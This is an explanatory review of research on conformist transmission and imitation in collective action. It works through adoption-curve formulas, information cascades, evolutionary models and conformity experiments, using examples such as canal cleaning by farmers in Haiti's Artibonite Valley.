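# Conformity and imitation in collective action: how people copy the majority or the successful, and what this does to cooperation

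## What does it mean to copy the majority, and why does it matter for collective action?

Frequency-dependent adoption means that a person's probability of taking up a behaviour depends on how many others already do it. Anthropologists, biologists, economists, psychologists and sociologists study it because many collective efforts, such as strikes, protests, tax payment and the upkeep of shared property, succeed or fail depending on what each person sees the others do. Much of the research compares copying behaviour that is common with copying behaviour that is successful. Where individual and collective interests conflict, the two can lead the same group to opposite outcomes.

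In the Artibonite Valley, Haiti's largest rice-growing region, farmers depend on shared irrigation canals and drains that clog unless somebody clears them. Farmers recall traditional work days, called kombits, that the community expected everyone to attend. *Collective action in games as in life* (Turiansky, 2015) reports that this custom had largely gone by the time of its fieldwork. The local irrigation association still organised between five and sixteen cleaning days in each block of land during the 2014 season, with a stipend below the usual daily wage. Only 11.5% of the 804 households in the study took part in any of them, though a clean canal benefits every farmer in the block, including those who stayed away.

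Suppose a farmer who has always turned up for the work days stops coming. The farmer may be copying the neighbours, few of whom still come, which is frequency-dependent adoption. Or the farmer may be copying people who skip the work days to earn wages and are visibly richer, which is payoff-based imitation. The farmer may also have found, after several seasons, that the extra harvest was not worth the days of digging. This is learning from one's own payoffs, and it requires no attention to anybody else. The attendance list looks the same in all three cases, so to tell the reasons apart, a researcher needs a situation in which they lead to different behaviour.

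### The adoption curve

Let p be the share of a population that shows some behaviour, such as coming to clean the canal. The adoption curve gives the probability that a person who is deciding will adopt the behaviour, for every p between 0 and 1. If the population is large and everyone decides afresh each round, this probability is also the share, p', that shows the behaviour in the next round.

The simplest rule, linear copying, is to pick one person at random and do what they do. On average, the share of people performing a behaviour then stays the same from one generation to the next, so the adoption curve is the diagonal, p' = p. Henrich and Boyd (1998) give an example in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*. If 60% of one generation performs a behaviour, 60% of the next will too, barring other forces.

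Conformist transmission means that people adopt the majority behaviour with a probability higher than its frequency. Newcomers adopt a behaviour with a 60% majority more than 60% of the time, and in Henrich and Boyd's illustration it might rise from 60% to 65% in one generation. Plotted against the behaviour's current frequency, the probability of adopting it forms an S-shaped curve, which lies above the diagonal when the frequency is over one half and below it when the frequency is under one half. Denton, Ram and colleagues (2020), in *Cultural evolution of conformity and anticonformity*, define anticonformity as adopting the more common behaviour with a probability below its frequency. Someone who joins a 60% majority with probability 55% therefore counts as an anticonformist, even though they side with the majority more often than not.

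### The majority of three

The usual formula for the S-shaped curve comes from Boyd and Richerson (1985), in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, in a chapter that already tied frequency-dependent copying to the evolution of cooperation:

p' = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

D sets the strength of the bias. When D = 0, the second term is zero and copying is linear. A positive D gives conformist transmission, and a negative D gives anticonformity. The factor 2p − 1 changes sign at p = 1/2, so when D is positive, the majority behaviour becomes more common.

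The formula follows from assuming that each person observes three others at random, the smallest number that guarantees a majority between two behaviours. *Model 5*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, lists the cases. If all three observed farmers come to clean, the observer comes too; if none does, the observer stays home. If two come, the observer comes with probability 2/3 + D/3, and if only one does, with probability 1/3 − D/3.

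Now set D = 1, so that the observer simply does what most of the three do. All three come with probability p³. Exactly two come with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any one of the three may be the absentee. Adding these gives

p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

and multiplying out the general formula at D = 1 gives the same thing. For other values of D, the bonus D/3 applies with probability 3p²(1 − p) and the equal penalty with probability 3p(1 − p)². The difference between them is D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1), the term that Boyd and Richerson add to p.

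If p starts at 0.6 and D = 1, the share after one round is 0.36 × 1.8 = 0.648. It then rises to about 0.716, 0.803, 0.899, 0.972 and 0.998, so a modest majority becomes nearly unanimous in six rounds. If p starts at 0.4, the share falls by the same amounts, to 0.352, then 0.284 and so on, and the behaviour dies out.

A rest point is a share that stays the same from one round to the next, p' = p. For any D other than zero this requires p(1 − p)(2p − 1) = 0, so the rest points are 0, 1/2 and 1. When D is positive, 0 and 1 are stable and one half is a tipping point. A small deviation from one half grows by a factor of about 1 + D/2 each round, so at D = 1, 51% becomes 51.5%. A small deviation from either end shrinks by a factor of about 1 − D, and at D = 1 a dissenting 1% falls to 0.03% in one round. When D is negative, one half is stable and the ends are not. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022),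 in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, let D run from −2 to 1 and report that below zero the population converges on an even mixture.

When exactly half of a finite population starts with a behaviour, chance determines whether it spreads or disappears. *Model 5* includes runs with 1,000 simulated people, evenly split at the start, with D = 1. In some runs everyone ends up with the behaviour, and in others nobody does. The average share across runs stays around one half, as it does under linear copying. A survey that pooled many villages could therefore show an unchanging average while each village was becoming uniform.

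The formula also cannot produce a curve that is very steep around one half, as *Conformity in mate choice* points out, because it assumes a sample of three people, which is a poor guide to a narrow majority. Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, use a more flexible curve, p' = pˢ/(pˢ + (1 − p)ˢ), in which a larger s means stronger conformist transmission. With s = 2, a 60% majority attracts 69% of learners, more than Boyd and Richerson's formula allows at any strength. With larger samples, anticonformity may also produce endless cycles or even chaos. But Denton, Liberman and Feldman find that with two behaviours and purely conformist transmission, the population still ends up uniform, whatever the sample size.

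Whether real adoption curves bend this way, and why evolution would favour people who copy like this, are disputed empirical questions. The arithmetic is the same for any behaviour, so the majority's choice spreads until everyone follows it, whether that is cleaning the canal or staying away.

### When cooperating costs something

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by defecting, yet all are better off if all cooperate. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, part of an economics textbook, has an example with four farmers and an irrigation project. Contributing costs a farmer $10 and raises the crop on each of the four farms by $8. These are the payoffs of one of them, Kim:

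| Other farmers who contribute | Kim contributes | Kim does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$2 | $0 |
| 1 | $6 | $8 |
| 2 | $14 | $16 |
| 3 | $22 | $24 |

Kim's $10 brings $8 back to her own farm, so contributing costs her $2 net whatever the others do. If all four keep their money for this reason, they each miss the $22 they would have gained had everyone contributed. Someone who takes the benefit without contributing is a free rider.

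In a public goods game, experimenters multiply the contributions to a common pot and share the result equally among all members. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* uses a version in which four players receive 20 units each and the multiplier is 1.6, so each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player. Each player ends with 20 units if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each.

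The three reasons for changing one's behaviour can lead to different choices. Suppose Kim and two other farmers contribute and the fourth does not. The contributors get $14 each and the free rider gets $24. If Kim copies the majority, she keeps contributing. She stops if she copies the highest earner, or if she experiments on her own and finds that withdrawing raises her payoff from $14 to $16. Now suppose Kim is the only contributor. She loses $2 while the others gain $8 each, and she quits under all three rules. In this game, conformist transmission can protect cooperation that is already common, but it works against cooperation that is rare. This is the basic reason the adoption curve matters for collective action. Imitation of the successful can be modelled with many different formulas, and the outcome depends on how people mix the rules.

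In other collective problems, such as the stag hunt, cooperating is the better choice if enough others cooperate. For example, two hunters might each get 4 for hunting a stag together, 3 for hunting a hare whatever the other does, and nothing for hunting a stag alone. Hunting the stag is then better only if the partner is more than 75% likely to join in. Everyone cooperating and everyone defecting are both stable, and the payoffs alone create a tipping point between them, even if nobody prefers to conform.

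The game that Turiansky's farmers played has roughly this structure. Four neighbours had ten days of work each and together had to spend 25 days cleaning a canal. Reaching 25 was worthwhile for the group, so a clean canal had to be worth more than 6.25 days' pay to each farmer. A farmer whose six days brought the total to exactly 25 would therefore have lost by withholding them. But a farmer who expected the others to reach 25 alone could still gain by free riding.

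In the snowdrift game, by contrast, a behaviour earns more when it is rare. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* describes two people in a car on a road blocked by snow, either of whom can get out and shovel. If getting home is worth 4 to each and clearing the snow costs 2, or 1 each if they share the work, then shovelling is better when the other person sits still (2 against 0), and sitting still is better when the other person shovels (4 against 3). In a large population with these payoffs, the two behaviours earn the same when two thirds shovel, and payoffs alone would move the population towards that mixture. Conformist transmission would push it away. Some papers, including *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics and Nature of Social Dilemmas*, count the snowdrift game as a social dilemma in a looser sense, but it falls outside the strict definition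 because defecting is not always the better choice.

### Evidence or expectation

An adoption curve shows how strongly people respond to numbers, but not why. The social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two motives in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", since others may know better. Normative influence is an influence to meet other people's positive expectations, because people who deviate risk disapproval. A farmer who sees a crowd at the canal may infer that the canal needs cleaning or worry about what the crowd will think of anyone who stays away, and often does both.

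Deutsch and Gerard's experiment used an easy task, matching the length of a line, in which three supposed fellow students gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. Each student went through two such series, so there were 24 chances to follow the others into error. Students did so 7.08 times on average when face to face, and 5.92 times when they sat behind partitions and answered by button. In a third condition, also behind partitions, the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors. Although this rewarded accuracy, the average rose to 12.47, and seven of the fifteen students spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the others. Information alone cannot easily explain why errors doubled when the evidence was the same. Even the 5.92 errors without a prize may not reflect information alone, because Deutsch and Gerard admit that many students had not grasped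 that their answers were anonymous. Each of these conditions also had only 13 to 15 students.

The Haitian study bears on the same distinction outside the laboratory. Turiansky randomly selected about 300 of the farmers for the canal game (277 of 841 in the published version, Turiansky 2021). In the following season, 14% of the invited farmers joined at least one real cleaning day, against 9.3% of the rest, a weakly significant difference. Months later, both groups gave similar estimates of how clean canals affect the harvest and how much labour cleaning takes, so the game had apparently taught the invited farmers little about canals. The increase came mainly from farmers whose neighbours had contributed generously in the game. Turiansky cautiously interprets this as a wish to conform to a norm. The farmers could also have been calculating that, if a few people cannot clear a canal, a day's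 work achieves more when many others turn up.

### What "conformity" can mean

Researchers use "conformity" in incompatible ways, as Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) complain in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*. Some mean that social influence overrides personal knowledge, whether or not there is a majority. Others apply the word whenever individuals end up doing what most people do, which can also result from linear copying, where people copy a behaviour in proportion to how common it is. Modellers of cultural evolution reserve it for disproportionate copying, where a behaviour shown by 60% of people is copied more than 60% of the time.

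"The majority" can mean most individuals or most of the behaviour an onlooker sees. Morgan and colleagues imagine a group in which two individuals perform one behaviour 25 times each and three perform another 10 times each. Most individuals favour the second behaviour, but an onlooker sees the first more often. Similarly, if a few people clean a canal very often, a passer-by could wrongly conclude that most people help.

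Copying the majority is also harder to define when people contribute to a common pot, because contributions are amounts. Heinrich Mora, Denton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity to continuous and discrete ordinal traits*, note that most models deal with unordered alternatives such as cooperate or defect, and far fewer with levels of cooperation. For traits on a continuous scale, researchers have usually taken conformity to mean a preference for the average. But if half a group gives nothing and half gives 20, the average is 10, which nobody gives. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, instead define conformity as a preference for clusters of common variants, and find that this fits data on human decisions better under many conditions.

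From here on, "conformity" means any tendency to move towards what others do, whatever the motive or strength. "Conformist transmission" means only copying a majority more than proportionally, so that the probability of joining it is greater than its share of the group. A farmer who joins a 60% majority with a probability of exactly 60% conforms but does not show conformist transmission.

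## Why would copying the majority be a sensible rule?

A newcomer to a farming valley who doesn't know whether the canals need clearing now could find out by trial and error, but might lose a harvest. Copying what most of the neighbours do is easier. Whether it is also wiser depends on how the neighbours came to do it and on what happens to people who do something else.

### Counting heads

The oldest argument for following a majority is a 1785 theorem by the French mathematician Condorcet. If informants judge independently, and each is more often right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the number of informants grows. Mercier and Morin (2019) start from this theorem in *Majority rules*, their review of how people use majority opinions.

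Suppose three neighbours have each inspected the canal, and each judges its state correctly 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for one neighbour picked at random. (The S-shaped formula at D = 1 is the same calculation, so it also turned 60% into 64.8%.) A majority of eleven neighbours is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each neighbour is right only 40% of the time, the majority is less reliable than a single neighbour, and a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time.

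All this depends on the neighbours having looked for themselves. Suppose the second and third neighbours each skip the inspection with probability c and repeat what the first one said. If even one of them does so, the first neighbour's opinion has two votes out of three and decides the matter. All three inspect the canal with probability (1 − c)², so the majority is right with probability

0.6 + 0.048(1 − c)²

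At c = 1/2 this is 61.2%, so three quarters of the gain is lost. In the group of eleven, if three people copy the same neighbour, the majority's accuracy falls from 75% to 65%, about what three independent observers would achieve. If five people copy the same neighbour, those six form a majority by themselves, so the majority is only as accurate as that neighbour.

A copied opinion is still some evidence, as Mercier and Morin note, since a person who repeats a friend's view probably has some reason to trust the friend. The experiments they review give mixed results on whether people discount such opinions enough. For copying to be sensible, informants must also be benevolent, not just competent. That may not hold in collective action, because a farmer who wants help digging has a reason to exaggerate how blocked the canal is.

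Pooling judgments can explain why people trust a majority about facts, such as the state of a canal or the likely turnout at a protest, but it gives them no reason to make sacrifices for others. In the irrigation example from CORE Econ's textbook, Kim earns $2 more by withholding her contribution, whatever the others do. If her neighbours each have a 60% chance of working this out, most of them will probably withhold, and a newcomer who follows the majority will learn to free ride sooner than one who copies a single neighbour.

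### Deciding in turn

When people act one after another in public, their opinions are rarely independent. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) both model people who see what others chose before them but not what those others knew. An information cascade begins when it becomes rational for people to ignore their own information and follow the others.

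In Banerjee's illustration, 100 people choose between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A is slightly more likely to be better, but 99 people have private information in favour of B. Suppose the one person whose information favours A goes first and chooses A. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so the second person also chooses A because of its slight initial advantage, and the rest follow.

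The steps are easiest to check if options A and B start out equally likely to be the better one. Each person gets a private signal that points to the better option with probability 2/3, so a signal for A makes A twice as likely as B to be better. Anyone who ends up indifferent follows their own signal.

The first person follows their signal, so everyone can infer it. If the second person's signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the odds are 2 × 1/2 = 1, so they are indifferent and follow their own signal. Either way, their choice reveals their signal. Suppose both chose A. The third person starts from odds of 2 × 2 = 4 to 1 in favour of A. A private signal for B only cuts this to 2 to 1, so the third person chooses A regardless. The fourth person learns nothing from that choice, faces the same 4 to 1 odds and also chooses A, and so does everyone after them. If the first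 two people disagree, their signals cancel out, and the third is in the same position as the first.

Both members of a pair receive correct signals with probability 4/9 and wrong ones with probability 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of pairs, one signal is correct and the other is wrong, and the process starts again with the next pair. One cascade in five therefore ends on the wrong option. Cascades also tend to start early, since ten people can choose without starting one only if five pairs in a row split, which has a probability of (4/9)⁵, or less than 2%.

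Joining in is sensible for each individual, since a person who relied on their own signal alone would be wrong one time in three. But the group does badly, because an endless queue of people who join in is right 80% of the time, while a vote among seven people with independent signals is right 83% of the time. The queue uses only the information of the pair that set off the cascade, since later arrivals do not reveal their own signals.

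A cascade is easy to break because it depends on so little information. If someone publicly reveals one more signal for B, the odds for A fall to 2 to 1, and the next person with a private signal for B is indifferent between the two and follows that signal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch used this fragility to explain why fads can suddenly reverse.

The model also implies an unusual adoption curve, because once one option leads by two, everyone afterwards chooses it, however large the crowd. If each of the first fifty pairs splits between A and B and the next two people both choose A, the count is 52 to 50, and everyone afterwards follows a majority of 51%. The model also assumes that an option is worth the same however many people choose it. That may be roughly true of a restaurant, but a day's digging on a canal achieves more when many others dig too.

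### What natural selection would favour

A good reasoner could arrive at either argument without a built-in tendency to copy the majority. Henrich and Boyd asked instead whether natural selection would give people such a tendency. Their model has several subpopulations, each living in one of two environments, and each environment favours one of two behaviours. In every generation, people first copy the previous generation and then look for evidence of their own. Those who find clear enough evidence act on it, and the rest keep the behaviour they copied. Some people then migrate, after which those whose behaviour does not suit their environment die more often. Occasionally, a subpopulation's environment switches to the other type.

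Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations of up to 300,000 generations, in which people inherited both their reliance on copying and the strength of their conformist bias, D. Each trait had 20 possible values, and at the start 99.99% of people neither copied nor conformed. In one series, individual evidence pointed to the right behaviour 84% of the time and the migration rate was 2%. When the environment stayed the same in 98% of generations, people came to copy 67% of the time and D rose almost to its maximum of 1. When it stayed the same in only 70% of generations, they copied 20% of the time, but D was still above 0.8. As long as there was a little migration, Henrich and Boyd found no case in which people came to rely heavily on copying without becoming conformists.

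Migration makes copying the majority more useful because most long-term residents have the behaviour that suits the place, while newcomers often bring one that does not. A person who copies at random will sometimes copy a newcomer, which hardly ever happens when copying the majority. In the simulations without migration, D settled at lower values because almost everyone was behaving correctly, so copying a random neighbour worked nearly as well as copying the majority.

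The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby objected to an earlier version of this argument. Right after an environment changes, the behaviour that now works is rare, so conformists would be expected to keep the old one. Henrich and Boyd's simulations suggest that this problem is less serious than it sounds, probably because most people in changeable environments learn for themselves and make the new behaviour common before the next generation starts to copy.

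If selection favours majority copying so widely, other animals that learn from one another should do it too. Pike and Laland (2010) drew this conclusion from the theory in *Conformist learning in nine-spined sticklebacks' foraging decisions*, but found surprisingly little existing evidence for it.

Eriksson, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Points in Current Theory of Conformist Social Learning*, argued that models of conformist learning unrealistically assume everyone knows all the available behaviours. In two models without that assumption, culture improved faster when people picked a behaviour at random than when they picked the most common one. Random copiers also usually drove out conformists. The two tended to coexist only when culture changed very slowly.

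Conformists are slow to take up improvements because, under the S-shaped formula, the share of people following a rare behaviour is multiplied by about 1 − D each round. At D = 1/2, a new and better way of clearing a canal loses half its followers each round and must double its following in some other way to survive. Under linear copying, any advantage lets it grow on average.

Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich (2012), in *Adaptive Social Learning Strategies in Temporally and Spatially Varying Environments*, replied that earlier models had focused on two behaviours and on change over time, and so missed the conditions that suit conformists best. Their main model has many places, each with its own best behaviour. Some people learn for themselves, which always works but reduces their chance of survival by c. Others copy a randomly chosen local person, and conformists copy the most common local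 behaviour.

Conformists who stay at home do the right thing, but those who move arrive with the wrong behaviour. If a share m of people move each generation, and the wrong behaviour reduces survival by w, conformists' survival falls by m × w on average. Suppose that learning for oneself reduces survival by c, and that finding out what the majority does has no effect on survival. Conformists then take over if c is greater than m × w, provided that the population reproduces fast enough to survive. With 10% of people moving and w = 0.5, for example, conformists take over if learning for oneself reduces one's chance of survival by more than 5%.

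Having more than two behaviours also helps conformists, because the people who are wrong are split among several behaviours. Suppose 40% of people have the right behaviour and 10% have each of six wrong ones. The right behaviour is then the most common, though most people are wrong. A learner who weights each behaviour by the square of its share picks the right one with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%. If the other 60% all had the same wrong behaviour, the learner would pick the right one only 31% of the time.

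Nakahashi and colleagues concede to the critics that when environments vary over time instead of from place to place, conformists survive only in a narrow range of conditions, usually alongside other types. They also leave the complaint about innovation largely unanswered. In their model, individual learners always find the best local behaviour and nobody improves on it, whereas Eriksson and colleagues were concerned with cultures that keep improving. Copying the majority therefore seems a good rule for a migrant where the locals have long known what works, but not where the best method is new.

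In all these models, a behaviour is equally useful however many people share it. If a bias towards copying the majority evolved because it helped people choose crops or tools, its effect on their willingness to clean a canal would therefore be only a by-product.

### Approval and coordination

Conformity can also be sensible because other people think less of those who deviate. Bernheim (1994), in *A Theory of Conformity*, models people who have different tastes but also care about their status. Others can judge a person's predispositions only by what the person does, and they give the most status to people they believe are near the middle of the range. When status matters little, people act more or less as they like and so reveal their tastes, but when it matters enough, many people with different tastes do exactly the same thing.

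Suppose farmers would privately like to give anything from zero to ten days' work to the canal, and their community thinks best of those who would like to give five. In this example, everyone whose preference lies between two and eight days gives exactly five. If a farmer who would rather give four stayed home on the fifth day, onlookers would infer that this farmer wanted to give less than two, because all the moderate farmers give five. The loss of standing could far outweigh a day's rest. Bernheim does not have to assume that people punish small deviations harshly, because the harsh judgement follows from this inference. Only farmers with extreme preferences dislike giving five days enough to accept the loss.

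This kind of conformity depends on an audience, so it should disappear when nobody can tell who did what. Copying others for information, by contrast, is just as useful in private.

Copying the majority is sensible when the task itself rewards matching, even if esteem plays no part. If 60% of oncoming drivers keep to the right, a driver who keeps right avoids a collision 60% of the time, and one who keeps left avoids it 40% of the time. The best choice is to keep right every time, whether or not the driver believes the majority knows anything about roads. The adoption curve therefore jumps from zero to one at the point where half of drivers keep right.

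Henrich and Boyd give the example of European shipbuilders, who did not adopt Chinese hull designs, which many people consider superior, because their skills and supplies of materials suited the ships they already built. But they doubt that such practical obstacles explain every custom. People in New Guinea did not put feathers on their arrows, although those on the coast had probably seen others do so for centuries, and the change would have been easy to make in small steps.

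In a social dilemma, matching the others has no benefit by itself, but social rewards can give it one. Suppose Kim's neighbours think less of anyone who departs from what most of them do, and that avoiding their disapproval is worth $3 to her. When the other three contribute, she gets $22 by contributing and $24 − $3 = $21 by withholding, so she contributes. When none of them contributes, she gets −$2 − $3 = −$5 by contributing and nothing by withholding, so she withholds. Full cooperation and full defection are now both stable, so the disapproval that sustains a work day can also keep anyone from reviving it once it has lapsed.

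### Inborn or learned?

People might also acquire the habit of following the majority in the way they acquire other habits, because it has paid off. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, turned this idea into a model. A person values an option according to its own features and according to the share of other people who choose it, f. In a simple version, the value is

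Q = w_option + w_others × f

The person learns the weights w_option and w_others from experience. After a choice that brings reward R, the weight on other people's choices changes by α(R − Q)f, where α is the speed of learning. If the reward is larger than expected (R > Q), the person relies more on others next time. The chance of choosing one option over another is 1/(1 + e^(−difference/β)), where "difference" is the gap between the two options' values and a larger β means more random choices.

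A person who starts with no bias toward the majority can develop conformist transmission after two rewarded choices. Suppose all their weights start at zero, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the middle of the ranges that Schultner and colleagues simulated. If they happen to pick an option that 80% of others chose and earn a reward of 1, w_others rises to 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.16. Faced with two unfamiliar options, they would now join a 60% majority with probability 58%, which is conformity, but slightly weaker than linear copying, which would give 60%. If a second unfamiliar option with 80% support also pays off, w_others rises to about 0.30 and the probability of joining a 60% majority rises to 65%, which is high enough to count as conformist transmission.

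Schultner and colleagues tested the model in six online experiments with 1,941 participants. In the first, 285 people chose 50 times between two coloured squares, one of which gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. They also saw computer-generated choices that were presented as those of 100 earlier participants. The majority favoured the better square for some participants and the worse one for the rest. Everyone then chose between two new colours that were equally likely to give a reward. On the first of these choices, 92% of those whose majority had been right followed the majority, compared with 30% of those whose majority had been wrong.

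In another experiment, participants chose among four options and were told that 65% of other people had picked one of them. That option was chosen by 73% of participants if the majority had been helpful earlier, and by 14% if it had been misleading. Recent experience can therefore push the share of people who copy a majority above or below the size of the majority itself. Participants learned in much the same way whether to follow or avoid options that had paid others well. When the majority's choice conflicted with the option that had paid others well, they tended to follow whichever cue had predicted their own rewards.

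In simulations, learners who started with no knowledge came to rely more on others' choices when they often moved between groups, and less when the environment kept changing. Nakahashi and colleagues found a similar contrast for natural selection. The simulated learners also relied much less on others' choices when an option became less rewarding as more people chose it, as in the snowdrift game.

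Schultner and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not rule out an inborn bias. The version of their model that generally fitted best lets people start with some weight on others' choices. The 92% and 30% figures also suggest an initial lean towards the majority, since helpful majorities pushed people further above one half than misleading ones pushed them below it. Adults in an online experiment could have been born with that lean or learned it from a lifetime of mostly helpful majorities, and only studies of young children could separate the two explanations.

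In *Reward is enough for social learning*, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) point out that social rewards such as approval and acceptance may also train people to copy a behaviour, even when it is not the best solution to a problem. Conformity can reinforce itself too. If people avoid unfamiliar plants by eating what most others eat, diets become more alike, and following the majority becomes an even more reliable way to avoid poison.

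In *Learning Together, Better, Faster*, Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) studied how long such learning takes. They simulated pairs of learners who receive unclear signals about which of two actions is right. One learner acts first, and the other sees that choice before acting. Pairs earned up to 14% more than solitary learners. When the two actions were equally likely to be right, the second learner usually came to copy the first if its own signal was weak.

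Learners with an accurate internal model of their surroundings typically settled on a stable strategy within ten to a few thousand steps, about twice as fast in pairs as alone. Those that learned only by trial and error took a hundred to a hundred thousand steps, and were slower in pairs. Learning slowed sharply when two strategies were almost equally good, but learners gained most of the benefit in about a tenth of the time they took to settle. These are idealised learners who observe one other individual, so the figures are only weak direct evidence of how long people take to learn to follow a majority.

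People have few chances to learn from collective action itself whether the majority is a good guide. They choose food every day, but the canal association in Haiti held between five and sixteen cleaning days in a season, and many people join a strike or a protest only a few times in their lives. They would therefore have to bring the habit of copying the majority from elsewhere. Another of Schultner and colleagues' experiments suggests that such habits do carry over, if weakly. After choosing between coloured squares, participants estimated the number of items on a screen and could revise their answer after seeing someone else's. Those who had learned that the majority was right were more open to influence than those who had learned the opposite, with a median score of 0.36 against 0.27.

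## Do people copy the majority more than proportionally?

To find out whether real adoption curves are S-shaped, researchers have to show people majorities of different sizes and record what they do. The best-known conformity experiments, which the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the early 1950s, mostly used one size of majority, with everyone else in the room agreeing.

### One person against everyone

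Asch asked groups of students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line. All but one student in each group were confederates following a script. In Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), the confederates unanimously named the same wrong line on 12 of 18 trials. The wrong line was off by at least three quarters of an inch, and students who judged alone hardly ever chose it. On those 12 trials, the 123 students who faced a group gave a wrong answer 36.8% of the time.

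Three quarters of the students gave in at least once, and 95% defied the group at least once. According to The Psychologist, a survey of 20 textbooks found that 16 mentioned the first figure and none mentioned the second.

Asch also varied the number of confederates and whether they all agreed. A single confederate had almost no effect, while three had about as much effect as a larger group. When one confederate in the group gave the correct answers, the students' errors fell to about a quarter of their usual number. Errors still fell to 9% when the dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's.

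*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments of this type, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The error rate averaged 29% and ranged from 0% to 60%. It was 25% in the experiments that followed Asch's procedure exactly, and in the United States it had declined since the 1950s. People erred more when the wrong line was closer in length to the right one. Whether the others learned a participant's answer made no significant difference, which is surprising if people conform to avoid disapproval, but only 14 of the experiments kept the answers from the group.

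Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence* (2023), repeated the experiment with students in Bern and analysed 202 of them. Each sat with five confederates, who gave wrong answers on six of ten trials. On those six trials, the students gave the same wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% if they earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. The same students then answered yes or no to five political questions after hearing four of the confederates answer. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of students agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points.

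None of this reveals the shape of the adoption curve. Suppose that a person copies others with probability σ and otherwise relies on their own judgement. When copying, they choose an option with probability f(p), where p is the share of the others who chose it. When judging for themselves, they choose it with probability b. Their overall probability of choosing it is

σ·f(p) + (1 − σ)·b

Linear copying and conformist transmission give different values of f(p) for any majority short of unanimity. When everyone agrees, p = 1, and f(1) = 1 in both cases. Experiments with a unanimous group therefore measure σ, the weight people give to others, but not the shape of f. Since b was close to zero for the lines, σ was about 37% in Asch's series and 33% in Bern. The political questions also measure σ. The term (1 − σ)·b is the same whichever way the group answers, so the 38-point gap between the two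 groups equals σ and is directly comparable with the error rates.

Asch's trials with an ally change p, but the result fits neither curve. One ally among eight others lowers p from 100% to 87.5%. Linear copying would then cut errors from 37% to 32%. Conformist transmission predicts an even smaller drop, because an S-shaped curve is nearly flat close to unanimity. If students copied the majority of three people, f(0.875) would be 0.96 and errors would fall only to 35%. They actually fell to about 9%. Most likely σ also dropped once the student no longer stood alone, which would explain why an ally helped even when the ally's answer was wrong too.

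### Majorities of different sizes

In *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012) varied the majority that visitors to Edinburgh Zoo saw. Visitors could answer a question such as "What do scientists do?" on a card, in writing or with a drawing, for a chance to win a small prize. Sixteen earlier answers hung above the desk, and the researchers controlled how many were written rather than drawn. The 35 sessions produced 738 usable cards. In *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context*, Claidière, Bowler and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment the following summer, with 75 sessions and 1,344 usable cards.

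| Written answers on display | Written answers from visitors, first summer | Written answers from visitors, second summer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 36% |
| 25% | 61% | 50% |
| 50% | 69% | 67% |
| 75% | 78% | 81% |
| 100% | 93% | 81% |

Visitors clearly responded to the display, but their response didn't follow an S-shaped curve. In the first summer a straight line fitted almost as well as a curve, and the slight bend was opposite to the one conformist transmission produces. Claidière and colleagues call this linear conformity, but the line's slope was 0.52, whereas linear copying as defined here has a slope of 1. By the formula above, visitors copied the display about half the time, and when they didn't copy, they wrote about 85% of the time. They preferred writing so strongly that when drawings made up three quarters of the display, no more than half of the visitors drew.

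A curve like this has no tipping point. Claidière and colleagues calculate that if each session's cards became the next session's display, writing would settle at roughly 80% of cards, even if the first display had only drawings. Under conformist transmission, drawings could have remained the majority.

Zoo visitors may have little at stake, but people who didn't care at all would have ignored the display. An earlier field experiment by Coultas (2004), which Claidière and colleagues summarise, also found little sign of conformist transmission. Coultas varied how many people in a room had put their keyboard cover on top of the computer, which people rarely do. Newcomers copied them more than proportionally only when the majority was very large.

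Laboratory experiments have found a stronger tendency to copy the majority more than proportionally. Efferson and colleagues (2008), in *Conformists and mavericks*, had some participants choose repeatedly between two technologies and see what they earned. Others saw only how many of the first group had chosen each. On average, this second group copied the majority more than proportionally, but individuals differed. Some followed an S-shaped curve, and the rest, the "mavericks", did not respond to the numbers. Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2012), in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, also reported a conformist bias when they tested nine predictions from evolutionary models, including effects of majority size, group size, confidence and task difficulty.

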